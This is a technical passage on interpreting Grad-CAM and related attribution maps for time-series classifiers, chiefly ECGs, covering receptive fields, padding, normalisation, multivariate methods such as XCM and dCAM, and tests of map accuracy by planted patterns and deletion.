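With padding, the worst error is about 7 time steps. Without padding it is 41, because the centres cover only the middle of the beat and the software stretches them over the whole beat. The plot also colours the last 11 time steps of that beat, although they cannot affect any position in the last layer.

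The remedy is to place each score at its centre:

```
centre = [S*n - P + (r - 1)/2 for n in range(N)]     # N positions
drawn  = numpy.interp(range(T_in), centre, M)        # T_in time steps
```

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, go further and spread each score over the input in proportion to the position's influence. In one dimension, their formula becomes

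D(t) = Σₙ M(n) exp(−(t − c(n))² / 2σ²),

where σ is the width of the effective receptive field. To measure it, they averaged the gradient of the last feature map with respect to the input over many images. In VGG-16, the result fitted a bell curve closely, with a σ of about 32 pixels in one direction and 33 in the other. That is twice the spacing of 16 pixels, so ordinary interpolation makes each score look much more local than it is.

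When Kim and colleagues kept only the top-scoring half of each image, the network's confidence fell by 40% on average with their maps and by 48% with Grad-CAM's. Their method also keeps a separate gradient at each position, as HiResCAM does, so the smaller drop can't be attributed to the upsampling alone. The spread map no longer adds up to the class score unless one divides each position's curve by its own total.

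### Zeros at the edges

Near the ends of the series, part of the receptive field is padding. This affects 13 of the 200 positions in the FCN and 4 of the 13 in the padded stride-2 network, nearly a third of that network's map.

Padding can create features that are not in the signal. If a flat stretch of 1, 1, 1, 1 is padded with a zero at each end, the slope filter (−1, 0, 1) gives 1, 0, 0, −1, so after the ReLU the network has detected a rise at the first time step. If that feature raises the class score, the map will highlight the start of the recording even though nothing happened there. Cropping the recording a little earlier or later is a simple check, because colour caused by padding stays at the edge of the plot while colour caused by the heartbeat moves with the beat.

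Padding is still useful for keeping the length constant, and *XCM* (2020), a network designed with Grad-CAM in mind, uses it for that purpose.

### Layers that mix the whole series

The receptive-field formula assumes that each layer combines only nearby values. Some common layers also combine distant values, and a position after such a layer can depend on every time step.

Normalisation over time makes the value at each position depend on all the others, and it is the easiest source of such dependence to overlook. If a layer subtracts a feature map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, the map (0, 2, 0, 2) becomes (−1, 1, −1, 1). If the last value rises to 6, the result is about (−0.8, 0, −0.8, 1.6). The second value has dropped from 1 to 0, although nothing changed at that position. Rescaling each recording by its own mean and spread before it enters the network has the same effect.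 Batch normalisation in evaluation mode does not, because its mean and variance are fixed.

Self-attention replaces each position's features with a weighted average over all positions, with weights that depend on the content. *CoAt-Mixer*, an ECG classifier for an enlarged left ventricle, uses self-attention. It takes a map of 125 positions from just before the global average pooling, resizes it to the ECG image and treats the red areas as the parts the model needed for its decision. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes the same practice, which is common for image transformers and arranges the features after the last attention block in their original places. Shortcut connections often carry each position's own features past the attention layer, so each position in such a map may still roughly match the same place in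 the input, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

A recurrent layer before the chosen layer makes each position depend on everything earlier, or on the whole series if the layer runs in both directions. *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (2026) compares Grad-CAM maps from before and after such a layer in one network, on five frames of heart ultrasound. The maps from before the recurrent layer were diffuse and varied between frames, and those from after it were more concentrated. The paper interprets this as the representation becoming more localised, but a feature after the recurrent layer may describe an earlier frame, so a more concentrated map does not necessarily show more accurately when the evidence occurred.

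Choosing the layer before the mixing keeps the positions local but makes the mixing part of the head. In that case, HiResCAM with a check is safer.

To check which positions in the chosen layer a time step affects, one can change that time step in the input and list the positions whose features change. If the layer is local, the features at positions outside the predicted range stay exactly the same.

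### The MathWorks sensor-fault example

MathWorks' sensor example from the last section is a good exercise because the location of each fault is known. The data are synthetic waveforms with three variables. In 10% of the series, the code creates a fault by adding a constant between 0.25 and 2 to all three variables for a short stretch. The text gives the length of this stretch as 4 to 20 time steps, but the code includes both endpoints, so the faults last 5 to 21.

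The network has two causal convolutions with filters of length 3, each followed by a ReLU and layer normalisation, then global average pooling and a linear layer. It classifies 98% of the validation series correctly. Always answering "Normal" would score about 90%, so if all the errors were missed faults, the network would miss about one fault in five.

If we consider only the convolutions, position n depends on time steps n − 4 to n, so a fault from step a to step b can affect positions a to b + 4. The highlight should therefore not begin before the fault, but it may run up to four steps past the end. For the shortest fault, four of the nine affected positions come after it. MathWorks marks the true fault with dashed lines, and colour just beyond the second line would not be a network error.

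The highlight may also be uneven. Well inside a long fault, all five time steps are raised by the same amount, which could look much like an ordinary high stretch of the waveform. The jumps at either end should be easier to detect because all three variables move at once. MathWorks says the map covers only part of the fault region for faults the network missed. The jumps in those faults may just have been small.

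This prediction depends on the layer normalisation, for which the code sets `OperationDimension="batch-excluded"`. MathWorks' *layerNormalizationLayer* defines this as normalising over every dimension except the batch, so the mean and spread used at every position come from the whole series. The five-step limit is therefore not strict, because a fault can shift the features everywhere, including at time steps before the fault starts.

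The shift is probably small for a short fault in a long series. To measure it, one can compute the map for the class score, taken from the linear layer, on both the series with the fault and the fault-free copy that the code keeps, then subtract one map from the other. At the default feature layer the map weights are the same for both, so any difference outside positions a to b + 4 must come from the normalisation. Another option is to retrain with `"channel-only"`, which normalises each time step separately and makes the five-step limit exact. MathWorks made this the default for sequences like these in release R2023a, saying that it usually suits them better.

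The normalisation also affects the choice between MATLAB's default feature layer (the second layer normalisation) and the last ReLU. If the ReLU is the feature layer, the normalisation becomes part of the head. Doubling every feature value before a normalisation leaves its output unchanged, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The class score therefore doesn't change when all the values are scaled together, so gradient times value, summed over the whole map, is zero. HiResCAM's positive and negative scores would cancel whatever the class score was. With `"channel-only"` they would cancel at each position, and the map would be blank. The default layer is therefore the better choice for this network.

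The code makes predictions in batches of 27, padding the series on the left so that all those in a batch have equal length, but it computes each Grad-CAM map on a single series without padding. Because the normalisation and the pooling both run over time, the class score used for the prediction may differ slightly from the one used for the map.

MathWorks concludes from maps for two correctly classified series that the network uses the fault "rather than spurious background features". However, the normalisation lets the background affect every score. The conclusion is plausible, but the difference between maps with and without the fault would test it much better.

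### Using an earlier layer

An earlier layer has smaller receptive fields and often closer spacing. For the padded stride-2 network and a beat of 200 time steps:

| Layer | Receptive field | Spacing | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 100 |
| 2 | 13 | 4 | 50 |
| 3 | 29 | 8 | 25 |
| 4 | 61 | 16 | 13 |

Moving from the fourth layer to the third halves the spacing and more than halves the receptive field. In the FCN, the spacing is already 1 and moving back one layer only reduces the receptive field from 14 to 12, so there is little to gain.

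When an earlier layer is used, the later convolutions become part of the head, so the scores are no longer exact shares of the class score. An early feature such as a slope may also support the class only in combination with its neighbours, which a single map weight can't represent.

Evidence from images is mixed. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to different layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 and found that localisation got worse as the layers got shallower. But *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) reports that shallow layers of VGG-16 still carry class information at high resolution, mixed with noise, and proposes adding up the maps from several layers after removing small gradients. *GAM* (2021) tested combinations of the last one, two or three layers of a DenseNet. Adding a second layer improved its own method but not Grad-CAM.

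Grad-CAM's poor results here may be partly due to averaging the gradient. In a shallow layer, the same edge can matter in one place and not in another, but Grad-CAM gives both occurrences the same weight. These results are therefore not strong evidence against using HiResCAM one layer earlier.

The last layer is sometimes too coarse. *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (Storås, Andersen and colleagues, 2023) used the second-to-last layer of an ECG network because the last one had only five positions. A reasonable approach is to start from the last layer and move back only if its receptive field is too wide for the question. For example, a position covering 61 ms can't separate a delta wave from the start of the spike that follows it. If the earlier layer's map peaks outside the stretch highlighted in the last layer's map, zeroing positions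 in both layers can show which map to trust.

### Reporting the resolution

Few time-series papers state how precise their maps are. MathWorks' newer ECG example colours 500 individual samples without giving the layer or its receptive field. A materials study, *Predicting the failure of two-dimensional silica glasses*, sets a better precedent by giving the resolution of each Grad-CAM map, from 32 × 32 cells in the first convolutional block to 4 × 4 in the last, and reporting how well the maps correlate with defects in the glass at each resolution.

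For a time series, the caption can give the same information in one line: "Layer 4, 13 positions, 16 ms apart, each covering up to 61 ms." A horizontal bar under the signal, as long as the receptive field, lets readers see the scale. Plotting the original scores as dots at the centres of their receptive fields distinguishes them from interpolated values, and grey dots can mark the positions that include padding. If an earlier layer mixes the whole series, the caption should say so instead of giving a receptive field, because any duration in milliseconds would be wrong.

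## Series with several variables

An ordinary one-dimensional network combines all twelve leads of an ECG in its first layer. Each filter has a separate row of weights for each lead. At each position, it multiplies each lead's values by that lead's weights and adds all the products into a single number. The resulting feature maps still have positions, but they no longer separate the leads. A Grad-CAM map for a twelve-lead beat of 200 time steps therefore has at most 200 separate scores, although the beat contains 2,400 measurements.

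Suppose a filter applies (−1, 0, 1) to each of two leads and adds the results. In one beat, lead I contains the toy wave 0, 0, 1, 4, 1, 0, 0 and lead II is flat. In a second beat, the leads are swapped. After the ReLU, the feature map is 1, 4, 0, 0, 0 for both beats. Every later layer receives the same numbers, so the class scores, gradients and Grad-CAM maps are identical too. HiResCAM also produces identical maps for the two beats, because it starts from the same feature maps.

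Trained filters usually weight the leads differently, but waves in different leads can still produce the same feature map. If a filter's weights for lead II were half as large as those for lead I, a wave twice as tall in lead II would produce the same feature map as the wave in lead I.

Plots can hide the loss of information about individual variables by repeating the same colours on every variable. *dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) shows this for two badminton strokes recorded with six variables. CAM highlights the same stretch of time on all six, so a reader can't see which aspect of the movement distinguishes a smash from a clear. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) interprets such a map more carefully for recordings of a moving skeleton, treating each score as the contribution of the whole pose at that moment.

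### Keeping the variables apart

Sliding each filter along one variable at a time produces feature maps with a row for each variable, so CAM gives a score for each variable at each time step. But if the variables stay separate until the pooling, no filter combines two of them, so the network can't detect that events in two variables coincide.

In *Explainable Deep Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series Predictions* (2019), Assaf and Schumann put the two kinds of filter in sequence. The first stage handles each variable separately, and the second combines them. Grad-CAM gives a map over variables and time when applied to the first stage, and a map over time alone when applied to the second. Their network predicted the output of solar plants from nine variables with 86% accuracy, compared with 87% for an ordinary one-dimensional network. They judged the maps by eye on two examples. A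 version of this design became known as MTEX-CNN.

### XCM: two branches side by side

In *XCM*, Fauvel, Lin and colleagues made three criticisms of MTEX-CNN. Its second stage takes only the first stage's output as input, so it can miss information about timing. Its fully connected layers have many parameters, which makes overfitting more likely on small datasets. Its layers also shorten the series, so the maps need upsampling.

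XCM runs the two kinds of filter in parallel on the raw input:

- One branch slides filters along each variable separately, then merges their feature maps into one that has a row per variable.
- The other slides filters over all the variables together and merges the results into a single row.

The network stacks these rows, applies another convolution, averages over time and classifies. Grad-CAM on the first layer of the separate branch gives the variable map, and Grad-CAM on the first layer of the combined branch gives the time map. Because of the padding, neither map needs upsampling in time.

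XCM had the best average accuracy rank among 11 classifiers on 30 public datasets, at 2.3, compared with 7.2 for MTEX-CNN. A variant of XCM with the branches in sequence had an average rank of 5.0, which suggests that the parallel design helps accuracy.

There is much less evidence for the maps. Fauvel and colleagues made 20 synthetic series with two variables, half of them for testing. Both variables were sine waves, and one class had a square wave in the first variable from time step 60 to 80. They measured the overlap between the square wave's location and the part of the map above 0.6, as a fraction of the area either one covered. For the one series they show, XCM's overlap was 0.65 and MTEX-CNN's was about 0.4. The sequential variant produced the same maps as XCM, so the improvement probably came from the padding rather than the parallel branches.

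Both networks' variable maps also had high scores at regular intervals on the second variable, which was the same in both classes. These scores are false positives, because the test was designed to find the right variable, although Fauvel and colleagues dismiss them as irrelevant because the pattern is uniform. Averaging the gradient could explain them, since it gives each filter's map one weight for all variables, even though later layers can treat the variables differently. Suppose a filter outputs 3 on both variables, and the gradient is 2 for the first and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both variables a score of 3. HiResCAM would give them 6 and 0.

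Evidence can also reach the class score through the combined branch, which the variable map doesn't cover. A faint variable map could therefore mean that the network relied mainly on that branch.

Avoiding upsampling does not guarantee precise timing, either. Cross-validation sets XCM's filter length at between 20% and 100% of the series. On 15 of the 30 datasets, the chosen filter covered at least 80% of the series, so a score at one position could reflect evidence from almost anywhere in it.

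Using XCM means training a new network, and its maps explain that network rather than a classifier already in use. The new network can be small. In the synthetic test, XCM had about 17,000 parameters, compared with 232,000 for MTEX-CNN.

### dCAM: shuffling the variables

Boniol and colleagues let every filter see all the variables, but in several different orders. A filter has one set of weights for each position in the order. For variables A, B and C, the network receives the rows ABC, BCA and CAB. It processes each row separately with the same filters, then combines the results by global average pooling. CAM gives one series of scores per row.

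A high score for the row BCA doesn't show that B matters. It shows that the network responded to that order, perhaps because C was in the second slot. To find out which variable was responsible, dCAM tries many random orders of the D variables:

```
for each of k random orders of the D variables:
    build D rows: the order and its shifts
    run the network and compute CAM for every row
    for each variable d and slot p:
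        add the CAM of the row with d in slot p to R[d, p]
divide R by k
mu[t]      = mean of R[d, p, t] over d and p
dCAM[d, t] = (variance of R[d, p, t] over p) * mu[t]
```

dCAM uses the variance to identify which variable matters and the mean to identify when. It treats a variable as unimportant if moving it to another slot doesn't change the score. The published formula scales the mean differently, but this doesn't change the shape of the map.

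Suppose a row scores 6 at some time step whenever C is in the first slot and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all orders, the scores for C in the three slots are (6, 0, 0), with a variance of 8. When A is in the first slot, C can't be there, so the scores for A are (0, 3, 3), with a variance of 2. The scores for B are the same. Multiplying each variance by the mean score of 2 gives 16 for C and 4 each for A and B, although the row's score depends only on the position of C.

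With D variables, the score for C in this example is (D − 1)² times the score for any other variable. With ten variables the ratio is 81, so the false credit is negligible, but with two variables the ratio is 1. dCAM needs at least three variables, because with only two it gives both the same score, whatever the network has learned. There are only two possible orders, and whenever one variable is in the first slot, the other is in the second.

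The variance also has no sign, so dCAM can't show that one variable supported the class while another counted against it at the same moment. Its scores don't add up to the class score either. dCAM also requires a network that is sensitive to the order of the variables. If a network responded identically to every order, its map would be blank even if it classified well.

Boniol and colleagues tested dCAM on two kinds of planted pattern. In the easier kind, one class has patterns in two random variables and the other has none. In the harder kind, both classes contain patterns, but two of them occur at the same time in only one class. The map score below is the area under the precision-recall curve. Random maps score about 0.02 with ten variables and 0.002 with 100. Both networks are versions of ResNet.

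| Difference between classes | Variables | Separate filters: accuracy | Separate filters: map score | dCAM: accuracy | dCAM: map score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns present | 10 | 100% | 0.92 | 100% | 0.38 |
| Patterns present | 100 | 100% | 0.92 | 97% | 0.26 |
| Patterns coincide | 10 | 53% | 0.025 | 100% | 0.43 |
| Patterns coincide | 40 | 51% | 0.006 | 58% | 0.05 |

Separate filters for each variable are simpler and give far better maps when each variable can be judged alone, but they fail when the class depends on a combination of variables. dCAM works in that case, as long as the network still classifies well. With 40 variables, this network was barely better than guessing, so it had learned little that a map could show. A plainer convolutional network with the same shuffled input still reached 88% accuracy on 40 variables, and its map score was 0.20.

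These tests used 100 random orders. In a separate test with 1 to 400 orders, Boniol and colleagues found that series with more variables needed more orders. They suggest checking what share of the shuffled inputs the network still classifies correctly. If the share is low, the map is probably poor, though a map can also be poor when the share is high.

Each pass processes D rows instead of one, so for twelve leads and 100 orders, one map takes roughly 1,200 times the convolution work of an ordinary forward pass. The network also needs retraining on the shuffled input, though this didn't usually reduce accuracy. Over 23 public datasets, ResNet averaged 77% and its shuffled version 79%.

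An independent test by Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, was less favourable to dCAM. They compared it with SHAP, which estimates the effect of each part of the input by masking many combinations of parts, on eight-variable recordings of the military press, a weightlifting exercise. They altered the parts each method scored highly and measured how much accuracy other classifiers lost. On a scale from 0 to 1, SHAP scored 1.00, dCAM 0.33 and random maps 0.07. dCAM also ranked the hips as the most important variables, while domain experts ranked them last. But dCAM took only 15 minutes, compared with 24 hours for SHAP.

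dCAM's attribution to the hips may still be correct for its own network, since the two methods were applied to different classifiers. The classifier used with dCAM was less accurate, at 79% against 87% for the multivariate versions, and may have relied on the hips.

### Extra terms in the Grad-CAM formula

Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, changed the formula instead of the network. Their method applies to feature maps that have both a time axis and a variable axis. If gₖ(j, t) is the gradient for variable j at time t, and F is the number of variables, the map weight becomes

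αₖ(j, t) = (1/TF) Σⱼ Σₜ gₖ(j, t) + β (1/T) Σₜ gₖ(j, t) + σ (1/F) Σⱼ gₖ(j, t).

The first term is ordinary Grad-CAM. The study calls the β term the time contribution and the σ term the contribution of the individual series. These names appear to be swapped as printed, because the β term is averaged over time, which leaves one value per variable and so distinguishes variables.

They tested the formula on a network that predicts how long a simulated jet engine will last. Because this is a regression task, they used the gradient of the predicted lifetime instead of a class score. They used 256 samples of 20 variables and 160 time steps, and varied β and σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The best setting was β = 0.9 and σ = 0, at the network's second layer. Increasing β improved most of their eight quality measures, but the σ term improved none. If the printed formula matches their code, the improvement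 therefore came from distinguishing between variables.

The measures are weak evidence for that conclusion because none compares a map with a known answer. Grad-CAM had the highest value on five of the eight, but two of those were ties on basic consistency checks, such as giving identical inputs identical maps. Two others, coherence and congruency, reflect how much removing the features that the map ranks as unimportant changes the prediction error. That change should be small for a good map, yet the study counts high values as successes.

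This remedy requires no retraining and little extra computation, but the network must still have a variable axis at the chosen layer, and the user has to choose β and σ. If global average pooling over both axes directly follows that layer, the gradient is the same at every variable and time step, so the new terms only scale the whole map by 1 + β + σ. If the gradient varies, HiResCAM uses its value at each position and has nothing to tune.

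### Scoring the input directly

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare these three remedies directly. The dCAM and XCM papers each compared their model's accuracy with MTEX-CNN's on datasets from the same public archive, but they tested their maps on different synthetic data. *ProtoTSNet* (2025) describes all three networks and notes that finding relevant variables with Grad-CAM requires a special architecture.

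Attribution at the input has no such requirement, because the variables are still separate there. The simplest version is feature ablation, which replaces one variable with background values and measures how far the class score falls. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, point out that it takes one forward pass per variable, and they apply it to a classifier without usable gradients. A twelve-lead ECG needs twelve passes through the existing network, which is much easier than training XCM or a shuffled network when the only question is which lead mattered.

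The main assumption is the choice of background. A series of zeros, a common default, may be unlike anything in the training data. Serramazza and colleagues got better results with the average of the class means.

Integrated Gradients gives a score for every variable and time step. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline series to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two series. *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) applies it to pressure sensors with three baselines: all zeros, each sensor's mean, and each sensor's signal with its mean removed. The scores reflect changes over time when the baseline is the mean, because the real series differs from it only in those changes. Removing the mean instead gives scores that reflect each sensor's average level.

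For a network already in use, Grad-CAM can show when the evidence occurred, and ablation can then replace one lead at a time within that stretch. But ECG leads overlap. Lead II equals the sum of leads I and III, so replacing only one of the three may barely change the score even if the network relies on what they share. Replacing only one also creates a recording that no heart could produce. Replacing related leads together avoids both problems but can't show which of them the network used.

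## Testing whether a map is right

The sum test and zeroing positions check the calculation between the chosen layer and the class score. A map can pass both tests and still highlight the wrong part of the heartbeat, because the receptive fields are wide or the map was carelessly stretched to the length of the input. Researchers test the finished map by inserting a pattern at a known place, deleting parts of the series, or randomising the network's weights.

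### Planted patterns

On a real ECG nobody knows in advance which time steps a network relied on. On synthetic data one can decide where the evidence is. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, describes a Python package for this. Each series is a background, such as random noise, plus a short feature that differs between the classes. The package records the feature's location as a mask, with 1 inside the feature and 0 elsewhere. This code plants a 10-step pulse in one class and a 10-step oscillation in the other:

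```
b = TimeSeriesBuilder(n_timesteps=100, normalization="zscore")
for label, shape in [(0, gaussian_pulse(amplitude=3.0)),
                     (1, seasonal(period=5, amplitude=3.0))]:
    b = (b.for_class(label)
          .add_signal(gaussian_noise(sigma=1.0))
          .add_feature(shape, random_location=True, length_pct=0.1))
train = b.clone(n_samples=1000, random_state=1).build()
test  = b.clone(n_samples=300, random_state=2).build()
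# ... train the network, then compute maps M of shape (300, 1, 100)
auc_pr_score(M, test, normalize=True)
```

The random location prevents the network from learning the pattern's position instead of the pattern itself. After training, we confirm that the network classifies the test series well, compute a map for each series, place the scores on the input's time axis and compare them with the masks.

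Suppose the pattern occupies steps 41 to 50. The map gives a score of 5 to six of those steps and 1 to the other four. It also gives a score of 4 to four steps just outside the pattern, and 0 to the remaining 86.

Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that lies inside the pattern. Here the scores inside add up to 34 out of 50, so it is 0.68. Relevance rank accuracy takes as many top-scoring steps as the pattern has steps, here ten, and is the fraction of them that lie inside the pattern. Six do, so it is 0.60. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduced both measures for rendered pictures of solid shapes, where a network answers a question about an object whose location is known.

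The area under the precision-recall curve uses every possible threshold. Each threshold selects the steps whose map values are at or above it. Precision is the share of selected steps that belong to the pattern, and recall is the share of the pattern's steps that are selected. At a threshold of 5, precision is 1 and recall is 0.6. A threshold of 1 selects 14 steps, including all 10 in the pattern, so precision is 10/14, or 0.71, and recall is 1. Weighting each precision by the increase in recall gives an area of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.71, or about 0.89.

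Ten of the 100 steps belong to the pattern, so a map of random positive scores gets about 0.10, the chance level, on all three metrics. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, rescale the area so that chance is 0 and a perfect map is 1. On this scale, the example scores (0.886 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.87.

The metrics can disagree completely:

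| Map | Area under curve | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Equal scores at the pattern's first and last steps, 0 elsewhere | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 1.1 inside the pattern, 1 elsewhere | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| The same positive score everywhere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

(Rank accuracy here is the average when ties are broken at random.)

Min-max scaling would raise the third map's mass accuracy from 0.11 to 1.00, because it turns the scores into 1 and 0. It would not change the other two metrics, which depend only on the order of the scores. Mass accuracy is also meaningful only for nonnegative scores. If ten steps outside the pattern in the example had scores of −3, the total would fall to 20 and the share inside would be 1.7, although a share cannot exceed 1. For a signed map, one can apply the ReLU for this metric alone and use the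 signed scores for the others.

Ties can inflate the area under the curve, and rectified maps have many ties at zero. Some code joins the points on the curve with straight lines, starting from a precision of 1 at a recall of 0. A blank map then gets (1 + 0.10)/2 = 0.55. Adding up the area in steps, as above, gives the correct 0.10.

Even a good Grad-CAM map may not reach a mass accuracy of 1. In an FCN with a receptive field of 14 time steps, a 10-step pattern can affect 23 positions. If the map highlighted all of them equally, its mass accuracy would be 10/23, or 0.43. A low score with a short pattern may therefore reflect the layer's resolution, and repeating the test with a longer pattern would show whether it does.

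### When the network uses only part of the pattern

The mask shows where the class-defining feature is, but the network may use only part of it. As with the MathWorks sensor faults, the jumps at the two edges may be enough to identify the class. A faithful map would then look like the second row of the table, with an area under the curve of 0.28.

This probably happened in experiments by Baer and colleagues. In one dataset, the classes differed only in whether the level stayed raised for 30 or 60 of the 150 time steps. A ResNet classified every test series correctly, but for the longer shifts the rescaled area was −0.10 for Integrated Gradients and −0.04 for occlusion, which hides parts of the series and measures the effect. Baer and colleagues suggest that the methods concentrated on the points where the level changed.

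Arras and colleagues designed their two metrics so that a map could score well without covering the whole object, but in the table only mass accuracy allows this. A more direct remedy is to test which part of the pattern the network needs by replacing the middle with background, then doing the same with the edges. If the predictions stay the same without the middle, the mask should include only the edges.

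The network may also use something outside the mask. Baer warns about unintended differences between the classes, and standardising each series can create one. A level shift of height 3 over 10 of 100 steps raises the mean by 0.3, so subtracting the mean lowers the entire background by 0.3. An oscillation leaves the mean roughly unchanged, so if one class contains a level shift and the other an oscillation, their backgrounds differ at every time step. To check for this, one can replace the pattern with fresh noise, standardise the series with its original mean and spread, and classify it again. If accuracy stays above chance, the network can identify the class from the background.

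Plain noise also makes the test too easy, because a map that highlighted anything unusual would highlight the pattern. Arras and colleagues prefer images with several objects, only some of which matter. The equivalent for time series is to add the same bump at a random place in series from both classes. A map of the difference between the class scores should give this bump little weight.

Passing the test shows that the method can locate this kind of evidence in this kind of network, but not that its maps will be right for a different network trained on real ECGs. If the test fails, the map may be wrong or too coarse, or it may correctly reflect a network that solved the task another way.

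### Deletion

Deletion tests a map on the real network and real recordings by replacing the time steps with the highest map scores, a few at a time, and recording how the class score changes. If the map is right, the class score should fall quickly.

Replacing almost any part of the input can disturb a network, so the fall in probability needs a comparison. The degradation score repeats the procedure with the lowest-scored steps first, subtracts the "highest first" probability from the "lowest first" probability at every stage, and averages the differences. If the probability of WPW goes 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 with the highest first and 0.95, 0.93, 0.92 with the lowest first, the differences are 0.25, 0.53 and 0.62, and the degradation score is 0.47. A score near zero means that the order made little difference, and a negative score means that replacing the lowest-scored steps first reduced the probability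 more.

Probabilities barely change when the network is very confident, so it helps to record the difference between the class scores as well. A correct map can also fail when the evidence is redundant, as with the two nearly identical beats in the max-pooling example, because deleting one beat leaves the other.

The shape of the deleted part also affects the result. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, describe one version of the test that replaces the top-scored steps individually and another that replaces a connected stretch around the peak. They warn that the second favours methods that highlight stretches, which would include Grad-CAM. The first may favour maps with scattered peaks, because replacing scattered steps adds jagged spikes that may disrupt the network wherever they fall.

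### What to put in the gap

Zeros are the simplest replacement. On an ECG whose baseline is zero, they turn the QRS complex into a flat line, often with a sudden jump at each end. In many benchmark datasets each series has a mean of zero, so replacing values with zeros is the same as replacing them with the series mean.

Löffler and colleagues replace values with the dataset average at the same time step, to keep the altered series closer to real ones. For heartbeats aligned on the QRS peak, this replaces the original QRS complex with an average one. The test then measures the effect of how the original differs from the average, rather than the effect of having a QRS complex at all. A map that highlights the QRS could therefore score well when the replacement values are zeros and badly when they are this average, and both results would be correct.

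A third option is to fill the gap with a generator, a statistical model that produces a plausible signal to match the surroundings. This avoids flat lines and jumps, but the result also depends on the generator.

Constant replacements cause a further problem when the network has a default class. Suppose it classifies a completely flat series as normal with a probability of 88%. A WPW beat that starts at 95% WPW will end near 12% once every step has been replaced, so a good map can score much better than a bad one. A normal beat that starts at 95% normal will end at 88% regardless of the order in which its steps are replaced, so its degradation score will probably be close to zero even if its map is perfect.

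In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real data. They tested five attribution methods, though not Grad-CAM, on two network designs and four benchmark datasets. With an InceptionTime network on FordB, a two-class set of engine-noise recordings, scores for one class clustered around zero under every replacement they tried, while scores for the other varied widely.

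They propose a class-adjusted score, which subtracts half the difference between the two classes' average scores from the overall average. With equally many series per class, this equals the worse class's average score. For occlusion on the similar FordA dataset, with a ResNet and zeros as the replacement value, the overall score was 0.130 and the adjusted score 0.005, so one class scored about 0.255 and the other almost zero. The replacement value also affected the results. On FordB with InceptionTime, occlusion's adjusted score was 0.039 when they replaced values with 0.5 and −0.076 when they used −1.

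Baer and colleagues attribute these differences to the network associating certain values with a class. Before running the test, anyone can check their own network for this by having it classify a series in which every value has been replaced.

### When deletion and planted patterns disagree

In the later study, Baer and colleagues applied both tests to the same maps. They planted four shapes (a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave and a trend) in noise. For each shape, they built one dataset in which the class 1 pattern had twice the amplitude of the class 0 pattern and another in which it was twice as long. They trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each of the eight datasets and tested Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the plain gradient. They deleted exactly as many time steps as the pattern had, replacing them with either zeros or noise like the background.

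Averaged over networks and methods, the maps located the pattern better in class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but class 0 scored better on the deletion test in six of the eight. For individual series, the average rank correlation between the two tests ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

The detailed results suggest a reason. For trends of different amplitude, with Integrated Gradients and zeros, the two networks gave opposite results:

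| Network | Pattern located, class 0 | Pattern located, class 1 | Deletion, class 0 | Deletion, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| InceptionTime | 0.45 | 0.59 | −0.01 | 0.72 |

In both networks, the maps located the pattern more accurately for class 1, but deletion scores were better for class 0 in one network and for class 1 in the other. This would be expected if the two networks default to different classes when the pattern is damaged. Part of the disagreement may also come from the masks, since the networks may have used only parts of the patterns.

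In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) directly compared two kinds of replacement, curves from a generator and ordinary "splicing", which ignores whether the result is realistic. The GRAIL attribution method scores whole regions, such as the QRS complex, by replacing them with generated curves. The researchers tested it and twelve other methods, again without Grad-CAM, under both kinds of replacement. They correlated the importance a method gave each region with the change in the network's output when that region was replaced.

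| Method | Synthetic, generated | Synthetic, spliced | ECG, generated | ECG, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.87 | −0.18 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.29 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| SHAP | −0.23 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

On the synthetic data, the choice of replacement reverses the ranking. Menadjiev and colleagues call this "teaching to the test", because a method that removes evidence in one way does best when the test removes it in the same way. Under the other methods' replacement, eight of the twelve methods in their table beat GRAIL on spliced ECGs, although they write in their summary of the results that GRAIL still wins on real data.

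Generated replacements are not a neutral standard either. The default generator's uncertainty was badly calibrated. It fitted the synthetic data worst, yet GRAIL had a very large advantage there. Switching to a learned generator (a variational autoencoder) on the same data slightly lowered GRAIL's score under generated replacement, from 0.66 to 0.61, but raised its score under splicing from −0.09 to 0.34.

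Another approach, Remove and Retrain, deletes the highest-scoring parts from all the training data and trains a new network on what remains, so the network is accustomed to the gaps. Arras and colleagues object that the result describes the new network rather than the original.

If a map passes a deletion test, the network depends more on the highlighted steps than on others, relative to the values that replaced them. Passing with two quite different replacements is much stronger evidence of this dependence. A failure counts against the map only after one has ruled out that the network predicts the class by default and that other steps carry the same evidence as the deleted ones.

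### Randomised weights

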